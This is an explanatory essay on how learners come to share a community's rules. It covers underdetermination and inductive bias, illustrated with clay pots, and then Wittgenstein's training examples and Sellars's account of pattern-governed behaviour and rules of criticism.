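# The problem of reproduction: how learners come to share a community's rules

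## What needs explaining when newcomers come to act alike

Members of a community largely agree in how they use words, count and sort things into kinds. Newcomers, most of them children, come to agree with them, although they meet only a small part of the cases and hear only a few corrections. The problem of reproduction is to explain how this happens. Its best-known illustration is Ludwig Wittgenstein's pupil, who must continue a number series after seeing its first terms. Psychologists have since studied the problem in children and in chains of people who each learn from the person before, and it has come up again with language models, which learn to use words from text that people wrote.

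Many writers explain what people do by the "practices" that a group shares. In *The Social Theory of Practices*, the social theorist Stephen Turner (1994) asked whether people can really share or inherit such practices, or whether that is only a figure of speech. He concluded that there is no plausible mechanism for transmitting or reproducing them. His question is the nearest thing to the "problem of reproduction", which is not an established label.

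### Thirty objects

Suppose a community has a word that it applies to some of 30 clay pots and not to the others, and its members agree about every pot. They teach the word to a newcomer by going through ten of the pots and saying whether the word applies to each. By the end the newcomer gets all ten right, and then has to sort the other 20 alone.

The word may or may not apply to each of the 20 remaining pots, so there are 2^20 = 1,048,576 ways to classify them, all consistent with the ten lessons. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) generalizes this count. If *n* objects each take one of *k* labels, and a learner has seen the labels of *m* of them, then *k*^(*n*−*m*) complete classifications agree with those labels. It adds that, for any object the learner has not seen, these classifications divide evenly among the possible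 labels. So 524,288 of the newcomer's options apply the word to pot 11 and 524,288 withhold it, and the lessons alone give no reason to favor either choice.

This is called underdetermination, which means that any finite set of examples fits many incompatible ways of continuing. The example has only 30 pots, but most real words apply to an open-ended range of things, so the number of ways to continue is unlimited.

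Suppose two newcomers have had the same ten lessons, and 20 pots remain to be sorted. If each tosses a coin for every pot, they will agree on about half of them, and on all 20 about once in a million tries. Now suppose both consider only four ways of sorting pots: by whether they have handles, by glaze, by height or by width of mouth. In the ten lessons, the pots with handles happened to be the glazed, tall and wide-mouthed ones too, so the lessons fit all four ways, even though these would sort the other 20 pots differently. If each newcomer picks one of the four at random, they will agree on all 20 pots one time in four. Because the lessons are the same in both cases, the increase comes entirely from what the learners brought with them.

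They brought an inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learner prefer one continuation over others that fit the same examples. The term doesn't imply prejudice or error. It goes back to the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, who defined a bias as any basis for choosing one generalization over another, apart from strict consistency with the training examples (quoted in *AI Biases as Asymmetries*, 2025). Mitchell's examples include factual knowledge of the domain, a preference for simplicity, and analogy with things learned earlier. A learner without any bias could not generalize beyond the examples it was given. Ebtekar and colleagues describe a statistician who starts by giving every possible classification the same probability. After the ten lessons, this statistician would be certain about ten pots and would still give each of the others a probability of one half.

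Even a preference for the simplest classification is a bias, because which classification is simplest depends on the language used to describe it. Ebtekar and colleagues ask the reader to guess a function on the numbers from 0 to 18 that gives 4 for 4, 8 for 8 and 11 for 11. Almost anyone would guess that it returns whatever number goes in, and so gives 0 for 0. A cubic formula modulo 19 fits the same three points but gives 9 for 0. If simplicity means a short description, the first guess is simpler only in languages that describe it more briefly. The philosopher Nelson Goodman made up the word "grue" to show a similar difficulty. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022), a thing is grue if it is green before some specified time and blue thereafter. In a language that had "grue" as a basic word and no word for green, the ordinary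 classification would need the long description.

The one-in-four figure measures how often the newcomers agree with each other. If the community sorts its pots by handles, one of the four options, each newcomer also has a one-in-four chance of matching the elders, and both match them one time in sixteen. If the community sorts by some fifth feature, the newcomers still agree with each other a quarter of the time, but they never fully agree with the elders. A shared bias can therefore make a generation uniform and also change the word. The options don't have to be equally attractive. If both newcomers go by handles seven times in ten, and by each of the other three features once in ten, they agree 52 per cent of the time (0.49 plus three times 0.01).

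### Regularities and dispositions

The elders in the example share at least a behavioural regularity, which is a consistent way in which members of a population respond to a kind of situation. Reproduction is the process by which new members come to share a population's regularity. Only some regularities raise the problem in an interesting form. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) contrasts eating, sleeping and breathing, which everyone does, with driving on the right, which is a convention in the United States. Americans could as well have settled on the left. Similarly, another community could have drawn the line for the pot word somewhere else, and a newcomer has to end up with this community's line.

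A regularity of this kind covers what people would do as well as what they have done. Even if nobody ever asks the newcomer about pot 23, it can be true that the newcomer would apply the word to it. This is a disposition, which is what an agent would do in given circumstances, including ones that never arise. A glass, for example, is disposed to shatter when struck, even if nothing ever strikes it.

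Dispositions are harder to infer from behaviour than this suggests, and two puzzle cases in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) also apply to learners. In the first, a fragile glass in good packing material does not break when struck, though many philosophers would say it is still fragile. Similarly, a tired or frightened newcomer may get pot 23 wrong and still be disposed to get it right under ordinary conditions. In the second, a styrofoam dish is not fragile but would break if struck, because a man within earshot hates styrofoam and would come and tear the dish apart when he heard its distinctive sound. Likewise, a newcomer can give the right answers by watching the teacher's face, with a disposition to read faces but none to sort pots.

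### Conforming to a rule and following one

Everything in the example so far could happen without anyone having a rule. People conform to a rule when they do what it requires, however they came to do it. Following a rule means being guided by it, so that what one does can be correct or incorrect according to the rule.

Conforming to a rule is very easy. Someone who writes 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 conforms to the rule "add 2", but also to any number of rules that require something other than 12 next. Yamada (2010) shows in *Rule Following* that whatever an agent does conforms to every rule of the form "do this if such-and-such is the case", where such-and-such is anything true at the time. A newcomer who applies the word to pot 11 on a rainy Tuesday conforms to a rule about handles, a rule about Tuesdays and a rule about rain. If the newcomer is following one of these rules, something other than conformity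 must determine which one.

In *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, the philosopher W. V. Quine (1970) illustrated the gap by imagining two grammars of English, one old-fashioned and one modern, that allow exactly the same sentences. In Denmark, the boys of one school learn English from the first grammar, and the boys of another school learn it from the second. They all end up sounding alike. Both grammars *fit* every boy's speech, but each *guides* only half of the boys. Both also fit the speech of native English speakers, but neither guides them.

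On Quine's account, a rule guides someone's behaviour only if the person knows the rule and can state it. By that standard, a newcomer who sorts all 30 pots faultlessly but cannot say how is not guided by any rule. In everyday usage, though, people follow many rules of grammar and manners that they could not put into words. The linguist Noam Chomsky's theory relies on this looser sense of following a rule, since it holds that native speakers implicitly have one particular set of grammatical rules in mind. Quine did not rule this out, but he asked what would count as evidence for it. If two grammars allow the same sentences, asking speakers which sentences are acceptable will never show which grammar they have in mind. The evidence would have to come from some further disposition, such as which rewordings of a sentence, or which inferences from it, they are ready to accept. That demand seems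 fair, and it applies equally to the rules for sorting pots.

### Three questions

Three questions about the newcomer are easy to confuse. The first is what causes the newcomer to respond as the others do.

Three kinds of explanation recur for why newcomers come to act alike. The first is common training, in which newcomers go through similar lessons. The second is common bias, in which they were already alike in the relevant way before the lessons began. The third is continuing correction, in which other people keep correcting newcomers, so the lessons never quite end. All three can be true together, and how much each must explain depends on the others. In the pots example, a correction given to a learner without bias settles only the pot it concerns, so after 19 further corrections there are still two ways to finish. A learner whose bias leaves four options may need only two corrections,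 if they concern the right pots.

Explaining agreement by a common bias also requires explaining where the bias comes from, and earlier learning cannot be the whole answer. Suppose the newcomer has already mastered 50 other words for the same 30 pots. This surely helps a human learner with the next word, but Ebtekar and colleagues prove that it helps only if the learner already expects new words to resemble old ones in some particular way. Otherwise, the original counting argument applies again, and all 2^30 classifications (a little over a billion) are equally open for word 51. The same problem arises for natural selection. Ebtekar and colleagues imagine creatures that each compute some fixed function and die on their first wrong answer. If every possible function was equally common at the start, the creatures that survive three days of tests do no better than chance on the fourth.

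The second question is whether the cause, once found, explains a shared rule or only shared behaviour. Suppose we have a complete causal account, covering the lessons, the newcomer's preference for handles and everything the newcomer would do with any pot. The newcomer then applies the word to pot 23, and the elders do not. The newcomer may have misapplied the community's word or correctly applied a slightly different one, and the causal account predicts the response equally well either way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rule-following describes the worry that facts about dispositions seem to concern what people would do and to leave out what they ought to do. Saul Kripke's sceptic raises this problem by asking what makes it true that someone meant plus and not a deviant function called "quus". One well-known response appeals to agreement with the community.

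A further difficulty is what "shared" means. In *Word and Object* (1960), as Pasanek (2004) records, Quine compared people who grow up in one language to different bushes trimmed into identical elephants. The bushes have the same outline, but their twigs and branches differ. If speakers are like that, they may have only their outward behavior in common. In *Practice Then and Now*, Turner says his earlier book questioned the idea that people who take part in the same activity have the same tacit possessions inside them. The second question is partly whether a shared rule requires any such inner sameness.

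The third question is what a learner's success on the tested cases shows about its grasp of the concept. Suppose the community tests the newcomer on ten of the 20 untaught pots and holds back the other ten. Someone who guesses at random passes once in 1,024 tries. Someone limited to the four options, one of which is the community's own, passes one time in four, provided that each of the other three gives a wrong answer on at least one of the ten. A pass is therefore strong evidence for the second kind of learner over the first, by 256 to 1.

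A passing score is strong evidence only if the examiner tested one newcomer rather than many. An examiner who keeps testing random guessers until one passes will find one after about a thousand, and that guesser will do no better than chance on the ten pots in reserve. Ebtekar and colleagues make the same point about a statistician who draws hypotheses at random until one does well on a held-out test.

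Even a perfect score, honestly earned, doesn't show that a newcomer follows the same rule as the elders. Suppose that among the 30 pots, those with handles are exactly those with a ring at the foot. One newcomer goes by handles, as the elders do, and another goes by rings. They give the same answers for all 30 pots. The second has achieved output matching, which means giving the responses a competent member would give on the cases tested, whatever produces those responses. Rearranging the 30 pots into different lessons and tests won't reveal the difference, but a thirty-first pot with a handle and no ring would.

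## Wittgenstein on training (1930s to 1950s)

Wittgenstein wrote about teachers and pupils throughout his later work, and the pupil with the number series is the most famous example. The main text is *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), a book of numbered remarks whose first part he had finished by 1945. He wrote many of the remarks as exchanges with an unnamed objector. He used the lessons to examine what people mean when they say that someone understands a word or follows a rule, not to propose a theory of child development.

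### Training before explanation

The book opens with Augustine's recollection of learning to speak as a child by watching his elders name things and working out which things they meant. Wittgenstein then describes a much simpler language, used by a builder and his assistant. It has four words, "block", "pillar", "slab" and "beam", and when the builder calls one out, the assistant brings a stone of that kind. Wittgenstein imagines a tribe that has no other language. Its children cannot ask what "slab" means, and the adults have no words to explain it, so they can only train the children (§§5–6). They direct a child's attention to a slab by pointing at it while saying the word, and they bring the child up to fetch stones at a call.

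Pointing at an object does not by itself determine how a learner understands a word. Wittgenstein says that the same pointing would have produced a quite different understanding with different training. If the adults had taught the children to step aside at the call "slab", for example, the word would have been a warning. He compares the pointing to a rod and lever, which make a brake only when the rest of the mechanism is there.

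Wittgenstein meant "training" literally. In the *Brown Book*, dictated in 1934–35, he said he was using the word as people use it of animals, whose trainers work by example, reward and punishment. Danièle Moyal-Sharrock quotes the remark in *Coming to Language* to show why a child's first lessons cannot be explanations, because the child has reactions but no words.

### Lessons in counting and reading

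In §143 a teacher trains a pupil to write the natural numbers. The teacher may begin by guiding the pupil's hand from 0 to 9, but the pupil must eventually continue alone. He may then write the digits in a random order, or make a systematic mistake, such as swapping each pair (1, 0, 3, 2, 5, 4). The teacher can try to break this habit, or accept the pupil's series and teach the usual one as a variant of it. If neither works, the pupil's capacity to learn has come to an end. Wittgenstein concludes that the effect of any further explanation depends on how the pupil reacts to it (§145). For instance, underlining the repeated digits helps only a pupil who takes underlining as a hint.

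Even if the pupil continues correctly, nobody can say exactly how far he must get before he has mastered the system. The objector replies that mastery does not depend on how far he gets, because understanding is a state that produces the correct answers. To test this, Wittgenstein describes someone watching another person write 1, 5, 11, 19, 29 and suddenly saying "Now I can go on!" (§151). The watcher may have found the formula *n*² + *n* − 1. He may have noticed that the differences are 4, 6, 8 and 10, or just recognized the series. He may even have thought nothing in particular and written down the next number, 41.

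None of these events is present in every case, and none would be enough. The formula could occur to someone who has no idea how to use it. The watcher is entitled to say that he can go on because of the circumstances, which include his having learned algebra and used such formulas before (§179). His past training is therefore part of what makes his claim proper, even though he is not talking about his past.

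Wittgenstein also discusses reading lessons in §§156–157, where "reading" means only saying aloud what is on the page, with or without understanding. An untrained pupil looks at a word and makes a sound that happens to be roughly right. An onlooker says that he is reading, but the teacher says that it was an accident. When the pupil keeps getting words right, the teacher says that now he can read. Wittgenstein thinks there is no answer to whether the pupil read that first word unless someone stipulates one, for example that the first word read is the first in an unbroken run of 50 correct ones. One could say that a machine like a pianola began to read when someone connected certain wires, but the change in the pupil was in his behaviour over many words.

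The objector suggests that knowing more about the brain would reveal when the "reading connexion" formed. Wittgenstein answers by asking what anyone knows about such connections (§158). This reply is less convincing now than it may have been in 1945. If researchers found a sharp change in the brain whenever pupils became reliable readers, teachers might reasonably start to use it to date when a pupil began to read. The example does show that teachers can tell who can read without such a discovery, and that they judge by a run of answers, since a single right answer can be luck.

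### The pupil who writes 1004

By §185 the pupil has learned to obey orders of the form "+*n*", and the teacher has tested him on numbers up to 1000. When told to continue "+2" past 1000, he writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012. The teacher protests, but the pupil says he went on in the same way. Repeating the old examples is useless, because they fit what he is doing as well as what the teacher wanted. He naturally understands "+2" as other people would understand an order to add 2 until they reach 1000, then 4 until they reach 2000, with the step growing by 2 at each further thousand. Wittgenstein compares him to someone who naturally responds to a pointing hand by looking from the fingertip to the wrist.

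This is underdetermination again, with a further difficulty for the teacher. The words for correcting the pupil, such as "the same" and "as before", are words he also applies in his own way. (Hannah Ginsborg later used the number series to ask what a learner has besides a disposition to give the right answers.)

When the teacher gave the order, he did not think of every step, and certainly not of writing 100036 after 100034. This is a problem for the view that 1002 is right because the teacher meant it. Wittgenstein allows that the teacher "already knew" that 1002 should follow 1000, in the sense that he would have said so if asked. He likens this to saying that one would have jumped in if somebody had fallen into the water (§187). The teacher had a disposition to give that answer, which did not require him to have thought through the whole series.

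Wittgenstein distinguishes two things people may mean when they say that a formula determines its steps (§189). They may mean that training has brought everyone in a group to use *y* = *x*² so that they all get the same value of *y* for each *x*, such as 9 for 3. In this sense, the formula does not determine the steps for people who have no idea what to write, or who each write something different with complete confidence. They may instead be using the phrase as mathematicians do, to separate formulas such as *y* = *x*², which gives one value of *y* for each *x*, from formulas such as *y* ≠ *x*², which does not. Someone must already know how to use formulas to draw this second distinction, so it cannot explain why people use them alike.

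In the next remark Wittgenstein asks how to tell what someone means by a formula. He answers that we can tell from the way we always use it and the way we are taught to use it.

### Where interpretation stops

Wittgenstein's earlier discussion of a cube drawing (§§139–141) raises a doubt about the view that understanding "+2" means giving it the correct interpretation. A natural reply to the pupil, that he has misinterpreted the order, assumes this view. Suppose a drawing of a cube comes to mind whenever someone hears the word "cube". Under some method of projection the drawing fits a triangular prism, even though it seems to rule out applying the word to one. Adding a diagram of the intended method does not help, because people could apply the diagram in different ways too.

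In §§198–201 he turns this into a general argument about rules. It runs roughly as follows:

1. People can take any expression of a rule, such as a sign-post or a formula, in more than one way.
2. Suppose that following a rule always requires an interpretation, meaning a second expression that replaces or explains the first.
3. People can take the second expression in more than one way as well, so it needs a third, and so on without end.
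4. Whatever someone does, some interpretation makes it accord with the rule and another makes it conflict. If interpretation were all there was, nothing would count as following a rule or as breaking one.
5. People do follow rules and break them. So the supposition in step 2 is false, and there must be a way of grasping a rule that is not an interpretation.

A walker who does not know how to follow a sign-post may not be helped by a second board saying to go where the finger points, because the walker may not know how to follow that board either. Adding a third will not help unless the walker can simply act on one of the boards. Wittgenstein says that this way of grasping a rule, by acting on it without further explanation, shows in what people call obeying the rule and going against it in actual cases.

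This is a good argument against step 2, but it assumes step 5, which Kripke's sceptic would not accept because he doubts that there is any fact about which rule a person follows. The conclusion is also mostly negative, since it leaves open what the other way of grasping a rule is.

Training supplies part of the answer. Wittgenstein explains the connection between a sign-post and his actions by saying that he has been trained to react to it in a particular way, and now does so. A trained walker turns the way the sign-post points without consulting any further sign, so the regress never starts. The examples the walker learned from also fit other ways of reacting, but he need not have considered them. Wittgenstein says that doubt was possible without anyone actually doubting (§213). If asked to justify reading the sign this way, the walker soon runs out of reasons, and then acts without them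 (§211). Wittgenstein says that he obeys a rule "blindly" (§219), meaning that he does not choose among alternatives.

The objector replies that training explains how people came to go by sign-posts, but not what going by one *is*. Wittgenstein answers that he has also said that a person goes by a sign-post only where there is a regular use of sign-posts, a custom. Suppose a farmer in a country without sign-posts trains a dog to turn left at a certain wooden post. The dog reacts reliably, but its turn isn't part of any custom. On Wittgenstein's account, training gives the individual a response that needs no interpretation, and the custom makes that response a case of going by a sign.

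Readers disagree about whether Wittgenstein still thought that rules determine what words mean. Kathrin Glüer and Åsa Wikforss take §198 to show that he gave up this earlier idea and put use in its place. William Child (2024), in *Following According to a Rule Is FUNDAMENTAL to Our Language-Game*, replies that in §198 Wittgenstein rejects only the idea that rules work through interpretations. Child says that chess is the game it is because of its rules, and that it has those rules because people play by them. In the same way, use could determine which rules a word has. Child's reading fits the text better, since the example in §198 is a sign-post, and Wittgenstein never denies that a sign-post shows people where to go.

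### Agreement in judgements

In §206, Wittgenstein asks who is right if one person reacts to training in one way and another person in a different way. He does not side with the majority. He observes that disputes over whether someone has obeyed a rule do not break out, among mathematicians for example, and that people don't come to blows over it (§240). An imagined objector takes him to mean that human agreement decides what is true. Wittgenstein denies this, saying that what people say is true or false, and that they agree in the language they use. He calls this agreement in "form of life" rather than in opinions (§241).

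Wittgenstein adds that communication requires agreement in judgements as well as in definitions (§242), and he uses measurement as his example. Suppose several people agree on what a metre is and on how to lay a tape along a table, but they get 90 centimetres, then 140, then 60, and no one can find an explanation. They would still share a definition, but they would not have a practice of measuring. When results are mostly stable, one person or even everyone in the room can misread the tape. The table's length does not depend on what people agree it is, though the practice of measuring it depends on widespread agreement in results.

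Stable surroundings matter too. Selling cheese by weight would lose its point if lumps of cheese often grew or shrank for no reason (§142). Wittgenstein also imagines a people whose speech sounds like a language but has no regular connection with what they do. If someone gags them, their actions fall into confusion without the sounds, but he says there is not enough regularity for us to call it "language" (§207).

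In a 1939 lecture quoted by Child, Wittgenstein went further towards making agreement the standard. He pointed to a coat and told his audience that tailors now call its colour "Boo". Everyone with a certain preliminary training, he said, would go on to fetch coats of that colour. But they would not have followed the *right* rules just by doing this, because "Boo" might have 10,000 meanings, and to know its meaning is to use it as other people do. This is plausible for a newly invented word, since only other people's use could make one continuation correct. It is harder to reconcile with measuring, where people can agree on a wrong result. The two remarks are compatible if agreement fixes what a word means and the facts then determine whether a particular statement is true.

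### Drill and training

English speakers use "training" both for what a dog gets and for what a surgeon gets. Gilbert Ryle distinguished the two in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). He said drill consists of repetition until the response is automatic, as when recruits learn to slope arms or children learn their tables. Training includes much drill, but the teacher also uses criticism and example to develop the pupil's own judgement. A soldier can slope arms in his sleep, but he cannot read a map that way, because each map presents something new.

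Peter Winch applied a similar contrast to the number series in *The Idea of a Social Science* (1958). A pupil who has learned to continue a series must write numbers that the teacher never wrote. Copying the teacher's figures over and over would show that he had not understood. Winch compared the pupil with a dog that has learned to balance a lump of sugar on its nose until it hears a command. The dog has acquired a habit, whereas the pupil has learned which ways of going on count as doing the same thing. But a dog that balances a biscuit after practising with sugar has also gone beyond its examples, so Winch's contrast depends on the further claim that the pupil has grasped a standard by which his continuation can be mistaken.

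### What the learner has to bring

On the simplest reading of all these passages, training only causes the ability. If a pill could give a newcomer the same dispositions, the newcomer would understand "slab" just as well, and the lessons would be of merely historical interest. Meredith Williams defends a different reading in *The Significance of Learning in Wittgenstein's Later Philosophy* (1994), on which the way people learn a rule helps determine what the rule is. She has support from the remark that we can tell how someone means a formula partly by how we are taught to use it, and from the one about pointing and different trainings. A defender of Williams can also accept that the pill would work. In a tribe that teaches children to fetch slabs, a newcomer who took it would be right to fetch one, but the tribe's lessons and corrections would set the standard for being right.

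Her argument depends on a problem about beginners, set out in lecture notes from the University of Warwick, *Peters and Initiation/ Williams and the ‘courtesy’ of elders* (2016). If a teacher points and says "This is N", the pupil must already know whether N is a person, a shirt or a hair colour. Definition by pointing therefore works only for someone who already knows a good deal of language. Training requires only that the pupil respond to conditioning. But conditioning seems to produce mere responses, while the pupil is supposed to end up using words in ways that can be correct or incorrect.

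In Williams's solution, adults supply what the beginner lacks. When a child reaches towards the stones and says "slab", the adults treat this as a request and either hand over a slab or correct the child. At this stage the child makes requests and judgements "only by virtue of a courtesy extended to the learner" by people who have already mastered the practice.

The Warwick notes object that some creatures respond to this courtesy and others do not, so the difference must lie in their cognitive make-up, and being treated as a speaker cannot be what makes someone a speaker. Cognitive make-up does matter, since talking to a cat as if it were making requests will not teach it to speak. But the conclusion does not follow. Only people with certain capacities can marry, yet being married is a status that other people confer. The passage that the notes quote from Williams also concerns what a beginner's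 utterances count as, and she can consistently say that a competent speaker no longer needs the courtesy.

Michael Luntley, in *Training, Training, Training* (2012), develops the point about the learner's own capacities. Wittgenstein's German word for training is *Abrichtung*. Luntley says that German speakers use it only of animals, and he takes it to mean stimulus-response conditioning. This creates a dilemma. If training is only conditioning, it is a mystery how it could lead to concepts. If it is a richer induction into a culture, it works only on pupils who already have concepts, so it cannot explain how anyone gets them.

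Luntley connects the dilemma with an argument by the philosopher Jerry Fodor. To learn the concept of a slab from experience, a child would have to experience slabs as alike in the relevant way, which seems to require already having the concept. Luntley argues that replacing experience with activity does not help, because the child's activity would have to be directed at slabs *as* slabs.

Luntley's solution is to explain how people learn to do one thing by repeatedly doing another. A tennis coach who wants a pupil to hit with topspin has her practise placing her front foot. A beginner on a bicycle practises riding towards a fixed point, because he cannot yet practise balancing. An archer who practises keeping her shoulders low can eventually notice what it feels like to draw the bow with her back muscles. Once the first skill is second nature, the learner can attend to something she could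 not notice before, and she practises that next. Luntley holds that this kind of attention does not depend on already having the relevant concept, and that it reaches only a little beyond what the learner has mastered. He finds the same idea in Wittgenstein. The builders' children need to have attention before adults can direct it, and in §208 the teacher lets the pupil "go his way" or holds him back, so the pupil must already have a way of going.

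This is a good case against the idea that conditioning alone explains learning. It less clearly explains how a first concept arises, because Luntley's tennis players and archers already have plenty of concepts, as he acknowledges. His account also explains how learners go beyond their lessons better than it explains why they go beyond them in the same way. Two newcomers sorting pots could both be attentive, one to the handles and the other to the glaze. Luntley would not regard this as a defect, since he thinks that practices are rarely just shared and that learners help to reshape them. But the agreement that Wittgenstein describes in §§240–242 still needs an explanation.

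Moyal-Sharrock appeals to reactions that human beings share. A hurt child cries, and adults teach it words that take the place of the crying (§244). She replies to Fodor that the learner needs no inner language, provided that other people already have a language and can build on the child's reactions. She adds that adults must pass on an attitude to mistakes as well as drill the child, and cites Wittgenstein's remark that children learning to calculate are also trained in such an attitude. Shared reactions explain why nearly all children can learn words for pain and why they look where a finger points. They explain much less about arithmetic, where a pupil may share every natural reaction to pain and pointing and still write 1004 after 1000 when told to add 2.

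## Sellars on learning without obeying rules (1949 to 1975)

Wittgenstein held that a trained walker follows a sign-post without thinking about it, and that this counts as following a sign only where people have a custom of using sign-posts. He did not explain how a custom the walker never thinks about can help to account for what the walker does. The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars tried to fill this gap from 1949 into the 1970s by showing how learners can act as they do *because of* a system of rules they do not yet understand.

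### The regress of rules

In *Some Reflections on Language Games* (1954), Sellars began with a thesis that sounds harmless, that learning to use a language is learning to obey the rules for using its expressions. He then set out an argument against it:

1. Suppose that learning to use a language L is learning to obey the rules of L.
2. A rule that tells people to do something is a sentence, and the sentence must contain an expression for what they are to do.
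3. A rule for using a word of L is therefore a sentence about that word. It belongs to a metalanguage, which is a language for talking about L.
4. To obey a rule, a person must understand the sentence that states it. So a learner must be able to use the metalanguage before learning L.
5. By step 1 again, learning the metalanguage is learning to obey *its* rules, which belong to yet another language, and so on without end.
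6. Nobody can have completed an endless series of earlier lessons, but people do learn languages. So the supposition in step 1 is false.

The regress is a problem only for learning a first language. An adult who learns French from an English textbook avoids it because she already reads English. English has its own words for talking about words, such as "noun" and "means", but they don't remove the problem. A child would have to learn that part of English first, and by step 1 would need rules for it.

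Sellars's regress concerns what a learner must have learned beforehand, whereas Wittgenstein's regress of interpretations concerns what a sign requires of someone who already sees it. Sellars's regress would arise even if every rule had only one possible interpretation.

In 1949 Sellars had accepted a similar regress but argued that it was harmless. He thought that rules about rules are repetitive, just as a rule for naming the name of a name repeats a rule for naming a name, so a learner does not have to master infinitely many different ones. He also denied that an inner statement of the rule must cause every instance of rule-governed behaviour. In 1954 he tried to explain how behaviour could depend on a rule without any such statement.

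### Conformity and wordless awareness

The easiest way to escape the regress is to replace "obey" with "conform to", because a child can do what a rule requires without having words for any of it. But if learning to speak were only learning to conform, a child's agreement with other speakers could be a coincidence. Two toddlers pushing chess pieces around a board might happen to make only legal moves for five minutes. They would conform to the rules of chess without playing chess, and the rules would not explain their moves.

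Another way out is to say that learners do obey rules, but that obeying a rule doesn't take language. Sellars attributed this view to an imaginary philosopher, Metaphysicus, who holds that a learner can be aware of what the rules demand and permit without having words for it. Sellars objected that this awareness would have to do everything a language does. To see a situation as one in which a rule demands a certain move, the learner has to classify the situation and the move, and infer that the move is now due. Sellars thought that people gain these abilities by learning a language, so on his view Metaphysicus explains the learning by abilities that result from it.

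He later attacked a wider family of such ideas as the "Myth of the Given". Akagi (2009), in *Sellars on Functionalism and Normativity*, describes the myth as the belief that some states are non-conceptual, like sensations, yet have the rational significance of beliefs. This part of Sellars's case is weaker than his objection to mere conformity, because many animals and infants who cannot speak sort things into kinds. Sellars can answer that they only respond differently to different things, but Metaphysicus would ask why that isn't already a simple form of classifying.

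Both escapes assume that if behaviour fits a system of rules, either it fits by accident or the agent has the system in mind and means to carry it out. Sellars called this a false dichotomy. "Accidental" can mean either unintended or coincidental, and some behaviour is unintended without being a coincidence. He needed an example of acts that occur because of their place in a pattern, although the agent has no idea of the pattern.

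### The bee's dance

A honeybee that returns from a clover field turns and wiggles in a dance that directs other bees to the food. It seems right to say that each wiggle occurs because it is part of the dance, but absurd to say that the bee plans the dance. Sellars reconciled these thoughts with a three-step history. At first, some bees happen to move in this pattern, and it would be wrong to say that they make each movement because of the pattern. Next, the "wiring diagram" that produces the pattern helps bees survive. Finally, heredity and natural selection spread the wiring until all the bees have it.

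One of the first bees to dance and a bee living thousands of generations later could have exactly the same wiring. They would move in the same way, and the same events in their bodies would cause the movements. But only the later bee wiggles because of the dance, since it has its wiring because its ancestors' dances led other bees to food. Sellars could therefore mention the dance in explaining a wiggle without giving causal power to an abstraction or to a mind that envisaged the dance, because the explanation refers to actual dances by earlier bees. Akagi contrasts the bees with falling bodies. A falling stone accelerates regularly, but no process of selection made it do so, and it cannot fall incorrectly.

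Sellars then moved from the history of a species to that of a single learner. He suggested thinking of one organism as a series of short-lived organisms, each inheriting its dispositions from the one before. New tendencies to behave take the place of mutations. The "law of effect", the principle from animal psychology that responses become more frequent when they are rewarded, takes the place of natural selection.

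Suppose a child says "red" at the sight of an apple, at first more or less by chance. Her parents smile, and when she says it of a lime they shake their heads. After some weeks she says it of red things and seldom of anything else. She doesn't intend to keep to a pattern, and may never have noticed one. But she keeps to it because her parents rewarded her for fitting it, and she would otherwise have lost the habit.

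Sellars called this pattern-governed behaviour. In *Meaning as functional classification* (1974), he defined it as behaviour that shows a pattern because reinforcement has strengthened the tendency to produce the pattern and extinguished tendencies to depart from it, not because of an intention to produce it. On his account, obeying a rule is more complicated because it also involves the language in which people state the rule.

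It is still unclear *which* pattern the behaviour occurs because of. In the ten lessons with the clay pots, each time the learner was rewarded for applying the word, the pot had a handle and was glazed, tall and wide-mouthed, so the rewards fit four patterns equally well. The same problem arises for the bees, because natural selection could act only on dances they actually performed.

In the human case, what the elders had in mind also helps to identify the pattern. They rewarded the newcomer because the pot had a handle, and would not have done so for a glazed pot without one, so they had a pattern in mind even though the newcomer did not. But this relies on people who already understand the word, and Sellars gave them a larger role in his later papers.

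### What ought to be and what someone ought to do

In *Language as thought and as communication* (1969), Sellars distinguished rules of action from rules of criticism. A rule of action concerns what someone ought to do, such as that people ought to keep their promises. Only an agent who understands the rule can obey it. A rule of criticism concerns what ought to be the case. Akagi repeats two of Sellars's examples, that clocks ought to strike on the quarter hour and that one ought to feel sympathy for the bereaved. Neither rule requires its subject to do anything, because a clock cannot act and feeling sympathy is not an action, but people can still find fault with a clock that strikes at ten past.

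When something ought to be the case, somebody usually ought to do something about it. If a clock ought to strike on the quarter hour, its keeper ought to wind and adjust it. Sellars applied this to speech. O'Shea (2018), in *Inferentialism, Naturalism, and the Ought-To-Bes of Perceptual Cognition*, gives the example that, other things being equal, English speakers ought to be disposed to respond to a red apple with the thought that it is red. A two-year-old can satisfy this rule without understanding it, as a clock satisfies the rule about striking. Her parents know how she ought to come to respond and, like the clock's keeper, are responsible for bringing this about.

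So the thesis that led to the regress was wrong about beginners. Akagi points out that some linguistic rules must be rules of criticism, because if all were rules of action, a learner would have to understand a language before learning one.

Sellars thought that a child who has only learned to say "red" at red things does not yet mean by it what adults mean. The child has learned a "language-entry transition", which leads from something in the world to words. Speakers also need "intra-linguistic transitions", such as going from "this is red" to "this is coloured", and "language-exit transitions", which lead from words to action, as when someone says "I'll answer the phone" and then picks it up. For Sellars, a word's meaning is its role in this network of transitions. German "rot" means red because it does in German what "red" does in English. Robert Brandom later built a theory of meaning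 around the transitions between sentences.

A learner can therefore share a word's role with her elders to varying degrees. Sellars imagined that Germans used "oder" only to mean "one or the other or both", while English speakers used "or" only to mean "one or the other but not both". For some purposes, he said, we might still count them as the same word. By the same reasoning, if a child applies "red" correctly but never infers "coloured", whether she has learned her parents' word may depend partly on why someone wants to know.

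An account of training also needs a way to tell correct transitions from incorrect ones, because the trainer must know what to correct. Going from "this is red" to "this is not coloured" is clearly a mistake about the words. Going from "this is a tomato" to "this is green" might be a mistake about the words or a reasonable guess that the tomato is unripe, and a record of how adults talk might not show which it is.

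### From learner to trainer

Sellars combined these ideas into an account of how a language passes from one generation to the next. The adults understand that a speaker ought to respond to red things with "red", so they encourage a child who does and correct a child who doesn't. This training leads the child to respond as she ought to without understanding that she ought to. She later learns in the same way to respond to words about words, such as "wrong" or "we don't call that red". These words let her state the rules she has been conforming to. She can then obey those rules, correct herself and other people, and eventually train a child as the adults trained her.

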